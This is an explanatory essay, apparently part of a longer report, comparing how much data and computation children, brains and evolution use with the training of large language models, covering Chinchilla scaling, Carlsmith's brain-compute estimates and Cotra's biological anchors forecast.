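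This is good evidence that children and standard language models learn differently, but weaker evidence about why. Memory and the speed at which children process speech both improve in the first three years, and this maturation depends partly on genes. Children also use words they already know to work out new ones, and that knowledge is a learned prior. Frank mentions both explanations, but the checklists can't separate them. The checklists also record what children say, so some of the acceleration may come from better control of the mouth and tongue. Larger language models can learn a new word from its context, but only after training on far more words than a child hears.

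### Priors from earlier in life

Adults bring a lot of prior knowledge to any new task. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by removing familiar cues from a simple platform game. In the original, players could see at once that ladders were for climbing, spikes were dangerous and a key would open a door. The altered versions kept the underlying game the same but replaced these objects with plain blocks, added decoy blocks, hid which surfaces could bear weight, made similar things look different or turned the game on its side. Removing several of the object cues at once raised the time people needed from about 2 minutes to over 20. Their exploration became nearly random, and many said they resorted to memorizing moves. A reinforcement learning program playing a smaller version of the game was mostly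 unaffected, because it had never used the cues.

Priors are therefore worth at least a factor of ten in this game. But the players must have learned during their lives that keys open doors, because no one inherits that knowledge. It is harder to tell whether people inherit or learn the expectation that things will fall, or stay in one piece when they move. Infants a few months old already have some expectations about objects, but by then they have also spent hundreds of hours looking at them. Dubey and colleagues measured the combined effect of inherited and learned knowledge.

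Learned priors explain many striking comparisons between people and machines, such as a teenager learning to drive in about 20 hours. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of general experience. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the waking hours of a 16-year-old. Waymo's 200 million miles come to only about 70 times those waking hours, although Waymo also trains in simulation.

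Priors that a child learns from language cannot explain the gap in language data, because the child's 200 million tokens already include everything it has heard or read since birth. The remaining possible explanations are non-verbal experience, whose amount is disputed, and whatever the child was born with.

### What a larger brain could save

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, and an adult human brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, about 370 times as many as the reference model has parameters. A formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, in the paper that introduced their model Chinchilla, shows how much this could help. They trained several hundred models and fitted the final loss *L* to the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

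L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the added loss from limited data. *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results.

The cost of training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so a developer with a fixed budget can buy 1% more parameters by giving up 1% of the data. At the best split, this trade makes no difference to the loss. The extra parameters reduce the second term by *a*% of itself, and the lost data increases the third term by *b*% of itself, so the two changes must be equal:

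a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Now suppose that the number of parameters becomes infinite. The second term disappears, and the amount of data can shrink to a smaller value *D′* until the third term alone is as large as both were before:

B/D′^b = A/N^a + B/D^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

Solving for the ratio gives the most data that a larger network can save:

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The answer is 8.5 with the exponents Hoffmann and colleagues published, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in that fit and obtained exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, which give 7.1. Patel uses the original constants and rounds the answer to 10.

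The reference run was not exactly at the optimum of either fit. Putting its own parameters and tokens into the full formula gives a maximum reduction in data of about 5-fold with the original constants and 11-fold with the corrected ones. A network of 150 trillion parameters would already achieve reductions of 4-fold and 9-fold, respectively. The uncertainty about how many parameters a synapse is worth therefore matters little, since even an infinite number would close only about one of the five orders of magnitude in the data gap.

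This assumes that a brain follows the same formula as a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether", and Frank's exponents also suggest this. Under the formula, the difference between learners could be small. With unlimited parameters, a learner would need 10,000 times less data if its constant *B* were 13 times smaller on the original fit, or 29 times smaller on the corrected one. Either a better learning method or useful built-in assumptions could have this effect, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. It also compares learners at equal loss, but the loss may not be a good measure of what a child has learned, because people are worse than even fairly old language models at guessing the next word.

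### The argument that the gap dissolves

The LessWrong essay behind the previous section's sensory estimates argues that no large mystery remains. It objects to comparing a person, who has evolved and learned priors, with a network that starts from random weights. It attributes the rest of the gap to the brain's size and to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a learner builds an internal model of its surroundings and practises inside it. Developers also have little reason to use less text while it is plentiful. Training on the same text up to four times, for instance, works almost as well as training on an equivalent amount of new text.

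The best evidence for the role of model-based learning comes from games. EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, learned each of 26 Atari games from about two hours of play. It started without any knowledge of objects or ladders and still beat the standard human score in 15 of them. It did very badly in some others, especially games that require a long search before any reward. In Private Eye, a detective game of this kind, it scored 100 points against about 70,000 for people. A better learning method can apparently replace human priors when feedback is quick, but has more trouble when the player has to guess where to look.

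The essay does not say how much each factor contributes. A rough estimate for language is that size could account for a factor of about 10 and repetition for a factor of 4. Together they reduce the ratio of 78,000 to about 2,000, which priors, richer experience and model-based learning would have to explain. Nobody has yet used a learned world model to train a general language model on as little language data as a child gets, so how much those three contribute is a guess. Byrnes would reject the factor of 4 for repetition, because he thinks mental replay replaces new experience in people.

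He also objects that machines would still do worse than a teenage driver if they had comparable prior experience. He says no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he argues, the self-driving car companies would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what they did. The essay's author replied that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 might learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, and put the chance at 60%. The computer in a car is too small to run such a network, so the companies' choices don't show whether it would work.

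### How much of the gap belongs to evolution

In one sense, evolution explains nearly all of people's ability to learn from less data than language models. Genes largely determine the size of the brain, how its synapses change, what a baby finds rewarding and when memory matures. But engineers can enlarge a network or invent a learning rule without repeating evolution or training on trillions of tokens. The analogy between pretraining and evolution therefore holds only if the tokens replace knowledge that a newborn already has.

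Patel gives two reasons to doubt that pretraining stands in for evolution. The genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model's weights, so evolution more plausibly supplied a good set-up for learning, including what the brain tries to predict or obtain. And if pretraining made up for a missing evolutionary history, a pretrained model should afterwards learn new skills as easily as a person does. Instead, developers hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language with far less teaching. An important exception to the second argument is that a large model can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing one example in its prompt. So pretraining does produce some of the quick learning that people have, but getting a new skill into the weights still takes many examples.

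How much of the data gap inherited priors explain depends on the skill. Models without an evolutionary history come within a few points of people on tests of ordinary grammar after training on 100 million words, which leaves little for inherited knowledge of grammar to explain. Inherited knowledge could matter more for the rare constructions that Chomsky had in mind, and for understanding objects, space and other people, where the same models score close to chance.

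For language as a whole, if size accounts for a factor of 10, inherited priors and learning methods can explain at most about four of the five orders of magnitude in the data gap. The true figure is probably lower, because models learn many things that children don't, and children learn a good deal without words. None of the experiments shows that inherited knowledge, rather than a better way of learning, accounts for even one order of magnitude.

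## Operations in a training run and in one human lifetime

The reference run used about 78,000 times as much language as a person encounters in childhood, but a language model probably does far less arithmetic per word than a brain. The gap in operations is therefore much smaller than the gap in data. Its size depends mostly on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knows to within a factor of a hundred.

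### Six operations per parameter per token

The cost of training a dense network follows from its number of parameters and the number of tokens. As a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. Backpropagation then runs through the network in reverse and does two more calculations of about the same size. One works out how the loss depends on each weight. The other works out how it depends on the signals entering each layer, which the layer below needs for its own calculation. Together they add 4 FLOP, so:

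training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For the reference run, this gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches Meta's figure. The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones in the same passage, which adds little unless the passages are very long. It also leaves out the arithmetic of changing the weights, which adds little per token because the optimizer does it only once per batch of 16 million tokens. For networks that are not dense, the rule includes only the weights that process each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them per token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the reference run.

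Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than pretraining, because the model has to generate the text before training on it. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes another 6. A model the size of the reference model would have to generate and train on about 12 trillion tokens before this phase used as much compute as its pretraining.

### The largest runs

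Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. In September 2026, the largest run it knew of was Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP), released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but labels the figure "speculative". If growth has continued at the same rate since Grok 4, the largest runs of December 2026 use around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but this is an extrapolation, not an estimate for any actual model.

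Developers rarely publish how much of the total goes to reinforcement learning. Its use does not always mean that a newer model takes more compute to train than an older one. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had not yet learned to scale up post-training productively and was under pressure to release a model quickly. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse this decline. These estimates cover only the final run that produces a model. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

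### How much computing a brain does

The usual figure for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a brain can, given the right software. His training is in philosophy, so he consulted more than 30 experts, and he compared four methods of estimating the figure.

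He put most weight on counting what the brain's cells do, starting with the electrical pulses, or spikes, that neurons send each other:

- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a spike 0.1 to 1 times per second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses per second.
- Modelling the effect of one spike on the receiving neuron takes 1 FLOP in the simplest models. Allowing up to 100 covers various complications.
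- The total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. With 10¹¹ neurons, each needing between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s depending on the detail of the model, this gives the same range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks learning plausibly fits within that range too, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. He expects the brain's other signals, such as hormone-like chemicals that diffuse between cells, to add little, because most are slower or less precise than spikes.

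The result depends heavily on counting spikes. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and it needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Multiplying that by the number of neurons gives about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight because a smaller network might be enough.

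The second method takes a task that computers already do and scales up the compute it needs, based on the share of the brain that the task uses. An efficient image classifier uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognize around ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If matching their accuracy takes 100 times more compute, and the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, then matching the whole brain takes 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The percentages are guesses, and as Carlsmith points out, it is not clear that an image classifier corresponds to any particular fraction of the brain.

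Physics sets a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, and one FLOP is enough to replace each operation, matching the brain takes no more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Neither condition has to hold, although several of the experts were confident that the true requirement is far lower. The last method infers the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information, by comparison with computer hardware.

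| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | Spikes, firing and learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Function | Edge and motion detection in the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Function | Networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Function | Image classifiers and the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical limit | Energy needed to erase information | at most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
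| Communication | Comparison with a single graphics chip | at most 10¹⁴ |
| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and that there is an under 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

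### What "brain FLOP" means

The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is an estimate of how much computation would be enough to match the brain's performance, not a measure of the brain's speed in the sense that a chip has a speed. Carlsmith's summary of his findings, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), compares the estimate to studying a steel bridge to work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job. The answer would not be the smallest possible number of bricks, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "is".

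We could instead ask how many FLOP/s it takes to do the brain's tasks in the way the brain does them, but this question has no single answer even for a simple computer chip. To reproduce how an old processor plays the video game Donkey Kong, a programmer could simulate every transistor, only the logic gates, or only the arithmetic the gates carry out. All three are correct descriptions of how the chip works, but simulating the transistors takes vastly more operations than the chip itself performs. Nobody knows which level of description in the brain corresponds to the chip's arithmetic. Carlsmith looked for a definition that would give a single number for the brain and the right number for a chip, but did not find a satisfactory one.

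As an estimate of the minimum compute needed to do what a brain does, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. If a better algorithm could do everything a brain does with 10¹³ FLOP/s, a lifetime of human thought would count as a hundredth as many operations in comparisons with training as the usual figure implies.

### The lifetime anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, turned the brain estimate into a yardstick for training. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) Ajeya Cotra supposed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity:

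10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

Stopping at age 18 gives 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The choice of age therefore changes the answer by less than a factor of two, whereas Carlsmith's range for the brain changes it by a factor of 10,000:

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Operations in 18 years | Operations in 32 years | Reference run, in 32-year lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 10²² | 3,800 |
| 10¹⁵ | 5.7 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 38 |
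| 10¹⁷ | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 0.38 |

The reference run used about 40 times as many operations as the central estimate for a human lifetime. But it falls within the range of lifetime estimates, so it may have used fewer operations than one person's brain does in a lifetime. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times the central estimate and five times the high estimate.

The model trains on 78,000 times as many tokens as a person takes in by age 18, but its training uses only about 65 times as many operations as the brain performs in that time, because the model uses fewer operations per token. Training takes 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹, or about 2.4 × 10¹², FLOP per token. If a brain performs 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP and takes in 200 million tokens by age 18, it performs about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per token, or 1,200 times as many as the model. Dividing 78,000 by 1,200 gives the factor of about 65. Much of the brain's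 computation is for vision, movement and keeping the body running rather than for language.

### Cotra's forecast

The lifetime anchor was one of six hypotheses that Cotra used to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Three of them assumed a neural network that runs on ten times the brain's FLOP/s and has around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The operations needed to train it would be:

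FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is as much data as a person would process in one second, such as three or four words of text. The number of data points grows with the number of parameters. The middle term, which Cotra calls the horizon length, is how much experience the model needs before its performance can be judged. This can be a single token for predicting text, but might be years for running a business. Cotra considered the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

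| Hypothesis | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome anchor (as many parameters as the genome has bytes) | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution anchor (all animal brains since the first neurons) | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
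| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra then projected when a developer could afford that much computation, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. The projection centred on the 2050s.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the method worked but one of its inputs was badly wrong. Cotra had estimated, mainly from a study of image classifiers, that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later estimated that efficiency had tripled each year. Combined with faster growth in computing, this meant that effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, not the 3.6 implied by Cotra's model and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson. Putting the newer growth rates into Davidson's version moves its forecast of human-level AI from 2043 to 2030. The retrospective finds that the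 choice of anchors mattered less, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly have changed the forecast.

### Why a thousand lifetimes

The lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP is about 10,000 times the 10²⁴ FLOP in a human lifetime. Most of the difference comes from a factor of 1,000 that Cotra chose "somewhat arbitrarily", though she gave four reasons for it.

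Models that were not close to transformative already needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. A person reading without sleep would need about 100 billion seconds, or 100 lifetimes of 32 years, to read that many. It is also 1,500 times the 200 million tokens that a child actually hears and reads. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, had 10,000 lifetimes of practice, and OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, had 200.

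A less efficient design increases training compute in two ways. A model that needs ten times as many operations per second as a brain will probably also have more parameters, and so need more training data. Cotra estimated that if a model takes ten times as much compute to run, it takes roughly a hundred times as much to train.

Her third reason was an analogy with other technologies. Raising a person is more like manufacturing a machine than running one, and a brief investigation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano had found that human products tend to take about 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts, but only 10 to 1,000 times as much to run. Finally, babies may start with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects. Even if engineers can supply these easily, finding out how could take extra computation.

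These adjustments bring the median to 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra then raised it by another factor of ten, to 10²⁸. Before that change, the hypothesis implied a substantial chance that a run no larger than AlphaStar's, at about 10²³ FLOP and $1 million, could already have produced transformative AI. It also implied a large chance that a run costing between $30 million and $1 billion would do so. Many companies could have paid for such runs but had not, so she ruled out compute requirements below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of those up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the hypothesis's probability.

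She gave what remained a weight of 5%, because she saw just two ways it could be true and considered both unlikely. A model could be much smaller than a brain and learn from feedback that arrives within seconds, or a brain-sized model could learn from far less data than any existing model.

### Past the anchor

Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6-FLOP rule, about a third of the operations in a human lifetime. Training runs reached 10²⁴ FLOP around the beginning of 2022. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, took about 0.9 × 10²⁴, and Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, took 2.5 × 10²⁴. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first model above 10²⁵. Grok-3 passed 10²⁶ in 2025, and Grok 4 reached 500 lifetimes' worth of operations the same year.

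If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, training PaLM took more operations than a person's brain performs by age 32, yet PaLM could not do most of what an adult can. Either its training was less efficient per operation than a human brain, or the brain performs more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, no known training run used more operations than a human lifetime until Grok-3.

Cotra's adjusted version is harder to judge. Grok 4 used half of the 10²⁷ FLOP that she first took as the median, but her figures assumed the algorithms of 2020. If efficiency has tripled every year, then after five years one operation does as much as about 240 did in 2020, and Grok 4 is equivalent to a 2020 run of about 10²⁹ FLOP, ten times her final median of 10²⁸. Cotra expected a transformative model to raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%, which has not happened. That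 counts somewhat against the lifetime hypothesis, but new technology takes time to affect growth, and she also gave some probability to much higher compute requirements.

Her reasons for dismissing the hypothesis have also weakened. At three tokens per second, the reference model runs on about 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, around 400 times less than the brain estimate, and it learned by predicting one token at a time. This is close to the small model with quick feedback that she thought unlikely to be enough. Yet models trained largely this way now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. She also cited the lack of large training runs in 2020, but that was poor evidence that such runs would not pay. Companies have since spent hundreds of millions of dollars on single models, and Epoch AI finds that spending on large runs is growing 2.4-fold a year.

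Her point about data has held up better. At the reading speed she used for GPT-3, a person would need 5,200 lifetimes to read the reference run's training text, about 50 times as long as for GPT-3's training text.

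## Operations over the evolution of brains

The evolution anchor, which counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, is far larger than the lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP. *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI* treats the two as limits on the compute needed to train a machine as capable as a person. The lifetime anchor is a lower limit if engineers' learning algorithms are less efficient than the brain's, and the evolution anchor is an upper limit if engineers can search at least as well as evolution did and evolution didn't get lucky. Most of the dispute about the evolution anchor is over whether it is an upper limit.

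### Cotra's estimate

Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the amount of computation going on in animals at a typical moment:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dated the first neurons to the time when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounded down. The typical animal in her estimate is a nematode, a tiny worm. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes are alive today, and the best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses. She assumed each nematode performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

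Seven billion human brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, nearly as much as the total for all the worms. But the human population was far smaller for most of history, while the number of very small animals has probably stayed about the same. Cotra therefore used the worms' total for the whole period.

The three factors are not equally uncertain. In the table, the range for operations per animal comes from applying Carlsmith's spike-counting method to a worm's 7,500 synapses. (Most of this worm's neurons send graded signals rather than spikes, so even this range is loose.)

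| Factor | Cotra's figure | Range | Width in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the first neurons | 10¹⁶ s | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ to 3.2 × 10¹⁶ s (600 million to 1 billion years) | 0.2 |
| Animals alive at once | 10²¹ | 10²⁰ to 10²² | 2 |
| Operations per animal | 10⁴ FLOP/s | 750 to 750,000 FLOP/s | 3 |
| Total | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 1.4 × 10³⁹ to 2.4 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP | 5.2 |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from how many small animals there were and how much computing each one did. The date of the first neurons hardly affects the estimate. Cotra says she spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other and that more research could easily improve the inputs.

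She calls the worm a stand-in for the "average ancestor", but 10²¹ is the population of an entire phylum, and nearly all of those worms left no human descendants. The anchor therefore measures all nervous system activity on Earth, most of it in lineages that did not lead to humans.

### An earlier count of neurons

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had counted neurons instead of worms. They were examining an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec that engineers should be able to build human-level AI because blind evolution managed to produce human intelligence. One version of the argument is that a fast enough computer could simply repeat the process, so they estimated how fast it would have to be:

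- There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. This is deliberately high, since many small insects may have only a few thousand.
- Adding the small crustaceans of the sea, birds, reptiles, mammals and so on might multiply the total by ten, to 10²⁵.
- Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s with a very simple model and 1.2 million with one that reproduces its electrical behaviour realistically. Dividing the neuron into many compartments can take up to about 10¹⁰. Models that treat groups of neurons together might need as little as 1 FLOP/s per neuron.

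Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The low end appears to be an error, because simulating 10²⁵ neurons at 1 FLOP/s each, a billion times faster than real time, takes 10³⁴ FLOP/s. A year has 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the corrected totals are about 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

Cotra's figure is just below the bottom of this range. With the very simple neuron model, the total is 3 × 10⁴⁴, about 3,000 times hers. A factor of about 30 comes from the number of neurons, since her 10²¹ worms with 302 neurons each have 3 × 10²³ neurons in total. Another factor of 30 comes from assuming more operations per neuron, and a factor of 3 from the longer period.

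The fastest supercomputer Shulman and Bostrom mention, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times faster, so even the low end of their range was a century away. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that nobody could repeat evolution by brute force in the foreseeable future, and that the argument depended on finding a much more efficient search method.

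### A limit from energy

Another method ignores the animals and asks how much computing the Earth's energy could have supported. Ege Erdil proposed it in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, a question posted on LessWrong. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), a review of objections to the anchor, set out his steps:

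- The Earth receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules from the Sun each year and radiates about as much back into space.
- Erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²³ joules at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space. The energy would therefore be enough to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a year.
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which makes each erasure a hundred times more expensive and removes two orders of magnitude.
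- Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes another two or three.
- Real physical systems use far more energy than the theoretical minimum, which removes four or five.
- Most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution, which removes two or three.

The reductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil used 11, which leaves 10³⁶ FLOP a year and 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. He offered this total as "sufficiently big to be safe" rather than as a best guess. It is 10,000 times Cotra's figure but lower than most of the upper half of Shulman and Bostrom's range. If brains performed no more than 10⁴⁵ FLOP over the course of evolution, the more detailed neuron models must use much more arithmetic than is needed to do what neurons do.

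Ahuja and Schmidt tried to lower the limit by assuming that the average joule reaching the Earth produced no more computation than a joule used by a human brain. This gave an upper bound of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or 2 × 10⁴⁰ if they counted the energy used by the whole body. Their best guesses were between about 2 × 10³⁷ and 9 × 10³⁷ FLOP.

The brain's efficiency alone can't produce bounds this low. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. A billion years of the Earth's energy is 4 × 10³³ joules, enough for 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. A bound of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP requires that only about one joule in three million passed through a nervous system. This may be about right, since plants capture well under 1% of sunlight and only a little of what they capture ever reaches an animal's neurons, but it is a guess about ecology rather than a physical limit. The review is also an unpolished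 draft that Ahuja and Schmidt wrote over two months, working about ten hours a week.

### The cost of an environment

Ahuja and Schmidt point out that critics of the anchor often confuse how much computation evolution actually used to produce human intelligence with how much people would need to produce it by simulating evolution on computers. The estimates so far all count or bound the computation in brains, but a simulation would need other things as well.

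Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that neurons respond to stimuli, so simulating them means also simulating the world the stimuli come from. A program that plays Go, for example, has to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network. Sempere does not estimate the extra computation, but gives two examples to show how widely it could vary. The computer game Minecraft needs hardware that can perform about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, while a supercomputer for modelling the atmosphere runs at 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

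Ahuja and Schmidt calculated totals from examples of this kind. Running the Minecraft hardware throughout the history of neurons would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running an older atmospheric simulation machine for that long would take 4 × 10²⁹. Even Sempere's faster supercomputer would add only 6 × 10³², less than a hundred-millionth of Cotra's 10⁴¹.

These additions are tiny because they assume one machine for the whole planet, but a computer running a single game of Minecraft could not simulate the surroundings of 10²¹ worms. If the environment instead gets as much computing as the brains, 10²⁵ FLOP/s, each of the Earth's 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres gets 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, equivalent to one Minecraft computer for every 25 square metres. If that is detailed enough, the environment only doubles the total. If every worm needs its own Minecraft computer, the total rises to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

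A blog post discussed in the review gives an extreme estimate, based on simulating every atom. It allows 1 FLOP per second for each of the 10²⁸ atoms in each of 10¹⁰ people, then multiplies by a million to include other organisms and their surroundings, and arrives at 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt consider 1 FLOP per atom far too low and the factor of a million arbitrary. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that anyone would need such realism. An artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning could be a better place to evolve intelligence than a copy of nature, and could take much less compute to run.

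A comparison of evolution with AI training can leave out the environment. The physical world already existed for animals to learn from, and language models get their text with almost no computation. The reference run's total excludes the thinking done by the people who wrote its training text. Adding the environment to evolution's total but not to training's would make the gap look larger than it is.

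### Whether evolution was lucky

A further problem is that nobody could observe a planet where evolution had failed to produce observers. Shulman and Bostrom imagine two possibilities. Human-level intelligence might develop on most planets that have life, or it might take so much luck that it develops on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, every civilization will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. If the second possibility is true, evolution used 10⁴¹ FLOP to produce intelligence on a very lucky planet, and anyone who repeated the process with the same amount of computation would almost certainly fail.

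It is disputed what our own existence implies about how easily intelligence evolves. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample of all the observers in some class, such as intelligent beings that evolved. All such beings will find that evolution succeeded on their planet, so the fact that it succeeded on ours is no evidence of how hard it was. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence also favours hypotheses with more observers, other things being equal. If intelligence evolves easily, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us as there would be if it evolved only rarely, which outweighs almost any evidence to the contrary. Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little, so they also consider what can be inferred from the evolutionary record under self-sampling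 alone.

Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved complex learning, memory and tool use separately from the human line. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Evolving clever animals from such a creature therefore probably did not take exceptional luck. This evidence does not show whether exceptional luck was needed to produce the first nervous systems, which evolved only once, or to get from clever animals to humans.

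The timing of evolution is some evidence of how unlikely that last stage was. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error and we hear only about the successes. In the successful attempts, the hard locks all take about the same time on average, whether they would normally take ten hours or a million years, and about as much time is left over at the end. The Earth would probably have stayed habitable for up to another billion years, so if evolution needed several very unlikely steps, they should be hundreds of millions of years apart. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one such step happened in the 6 million years since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Erdil goes further and argues that the whole change from apes to humans was too quick to have been one.

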